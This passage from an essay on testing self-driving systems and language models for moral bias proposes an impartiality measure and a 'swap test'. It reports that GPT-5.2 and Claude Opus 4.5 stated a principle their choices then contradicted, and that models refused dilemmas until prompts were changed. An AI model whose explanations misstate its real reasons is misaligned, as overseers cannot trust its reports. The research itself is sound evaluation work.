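where mⱼ is the model's gap for factor j and hⱼ is the human gap. Larger models were closer to people, roughly following D ∝ S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger multiplies D by 10^(−0.10), about 0.79, so the distance falls by 21 per cent. Reasoning at length also brought models closer to people, especially small ones.

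Takemoto describes a lower D as better moral alignment, but notes that it means closeness to an average drawn mostly from Western participants, not to a universal standard. A low D is the wrong target for a car that has to be impartial. The human gap for age is 0.49, and an impartial model's gap would be zero. That difference alone would put the model at a distance of 0.49 from people, and the full distance would be greater because its gaps for sex, fitness and status would also be zero.

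Suppose a small model has an age gap of 0.10 and otherwise matches people exactly. Its distance from them is 0.39. If a larger version has an age gap of 0.40, the distance falls to 0.09, but the model now favours the young four times as strongly. Becoming more human can also reduce partiality, as when a model with an age gap of 0.80 moves to 0.49. D alone cannot distinguish these cases. A better measure for our purpose would leave out the human answers and calculate how far a model is from zero on the four personal features:

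√(age² + sex² + fitness² + status²)

Takemoto has published all nine gaps for every model, so other researchers could calculate this.

Using local preferences as the standard would make the comparison less Western, but it would not solve the problem, because a country's average answer is no more an impartial rule than the world's. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes this approach with country-level results from the Moral Machine, such as Japan's gap of 0.374 for saving the larger group.

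Bigman and Gray's objection to forced choices also applies to models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer such dilemmas in initial tests because of their built-in safety mechanisms. An answer obtained by changing the prompt may partly reflect the new prompt. But refusing to choose would not help a car, which would still hit somebody.

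A model's answers to text scenarios can reveal a tendency that engineers should look for in a car, but they can't show that the car has it. The scenarios specify who everyone is and who will die, and the model replies in words. A driving system has to work out who is there from sensor data and produce a path in a fraction of a second. A car whose model would write "spare the child" might fail to detect the child at all.

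A model's stated principle is not reliable evidence either. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course. Its explanation was that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so chance might explain a single reversal, but anyone relying on the explanation would have predicted the second choice wrongly.

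### The swap test

Mayne and colleagues found the reversal by changing who was in each path and keeping the rest of the dilemma the same. A swap test applies the same method to a car. Testers repeat a run with only the person changed and compare the paths the car chooses.

Suppose testers simulate a brake failure with a man ahead and a woman at the roadside. They run the scene 1,000 times with small random variations in the sensor data and count how often the car swerves. Then they exchange the man and the woman, keeping their positions, movements and clothing the same, and run it another 1,000 times. Three cars might give these invented results:

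| | Swerves with the man ahead | Swerves with the woman ahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 510 of 1,000 | 495 of 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| Car B | 600 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 15 points |
| Car C | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 points |

Car B fails because it swerves more often when that saves the man. Over the 2,000 runs, it hits the woman 1,150 times and the man 850 times. Car A passes because an impartial car that swerved half the time would often show a difference of up to about four points by chance. Car C also passes because it always stays on course. Detecting a bias as small as two points would take nearly 10,000 runs of each version.

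Testers should compare when the car starts to brake and how much room it leaves, as well as who it hits, because a car that brakes later for men on ordinary trips may never hit one during the test. They should also run the test once by changing the sensor data and once by changing only the description that reaches the planner. If the car fails only the first test, the fault is probably in detection.

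Yoldas and colleagues ran a test of this kind on language models. They took 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added a few words about who the pedestrian was, and asked whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small open model with eight billion parameters, stopped for 92 per cent of pedestrians whose sex wasn't mentioned, 61 per cent of those described as female, and only 10 per cent of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 almost always stopped, but its rate fell to 95 per cent for pedestrians described as paralysed. GPT-4o showed only small differences, such as half a percentage point between some religions.

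These results are still about text, and most of the models were small. They do support Bigman and Gray's suggestion of leaving personal features out of the input, because the models on average stopped more often without them. But those features can get back into the input. When the researchers had a vision-language model describe the images, it mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being asked to.

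Images are harder to test because two photographs seldom differ only in who is crossing. For vision-language models, Yoldas and colleagues had to compare different scenes and rely on each model's own classification of the pedestrian. Qwen-2.5-VL's answers rarely had the car stop for anyone, but the rate was 7 per cent for people it classified as fair-skinned and zero for those it classified as having very dark skin. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that this test is weaker, since something else about the scenes might explain the gap.

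Editing the images is one way around this. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took real camera frames and either erased a pedestrian or darkened the frame to look like night, then compared the paths planned by six learned driving systems, including Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. Their results are directly relevant to what a swap test can show, although they did not swap one person for another.

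The systems barely responded to the pedestrian. In 787 cases, the path planned with the pedestrian removed from the image would have passed within a metre of them. Restoring the pedestrian led to genuine avoidance in only 15 of those cases (1.9 per cent). For every system, the median change in clearance was at most three centimetres. If a plan hardly changes when a person is removed from the image, it will hardly change when a woman replaces a man, so a system could pass a swap test because it barely responds to any pedestrian.

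Testers should therefore first check that the car responds to people at all. They also need a control, because darkening the frame moved the planned paths two to four times as far as erasing the pedestrian did. An edit that replaced a man with a woman might change the path just by darkening a few pixels. Replacing the man with another man of the same age and build would show how much of the change comes from the editing.

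Yang and colleagues' figures call for some caution because they replayed recorded footage, so the planned path could not affect what happened next, and some of the systems were given unfamiliar kinds of images. A simulator that responds to the car would be better for a swap test. Waymo already generates synthetic camera and lidar data for its simulations, so it seems to have much of what the test requires. Waymo's examples of the faults its automated critic looks for concern safety, traffic law and comfort.

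A pass would be good evidence that the exchanged feature does not affect the car's choice in scenes like those in the test. It would not show that other features, or combinations of features, have no effect. Qwen-3's stopping rates were especially low for some combinations of sex with disability, ethnicity or age, which a test of sex alone would miss. Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average, for instance if the car favours men by day and women at night, so testers would have to report results separately for each kind of scene.

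A swap test also misses some inequalities that arise before the test begins. A car that slows down less in districts where most residents are poor may pass every swap there, because it treats everyone on the same street alike. Testers would have to repeat the swaps with each new version of the software, since companies keep retraining their networks on new data.
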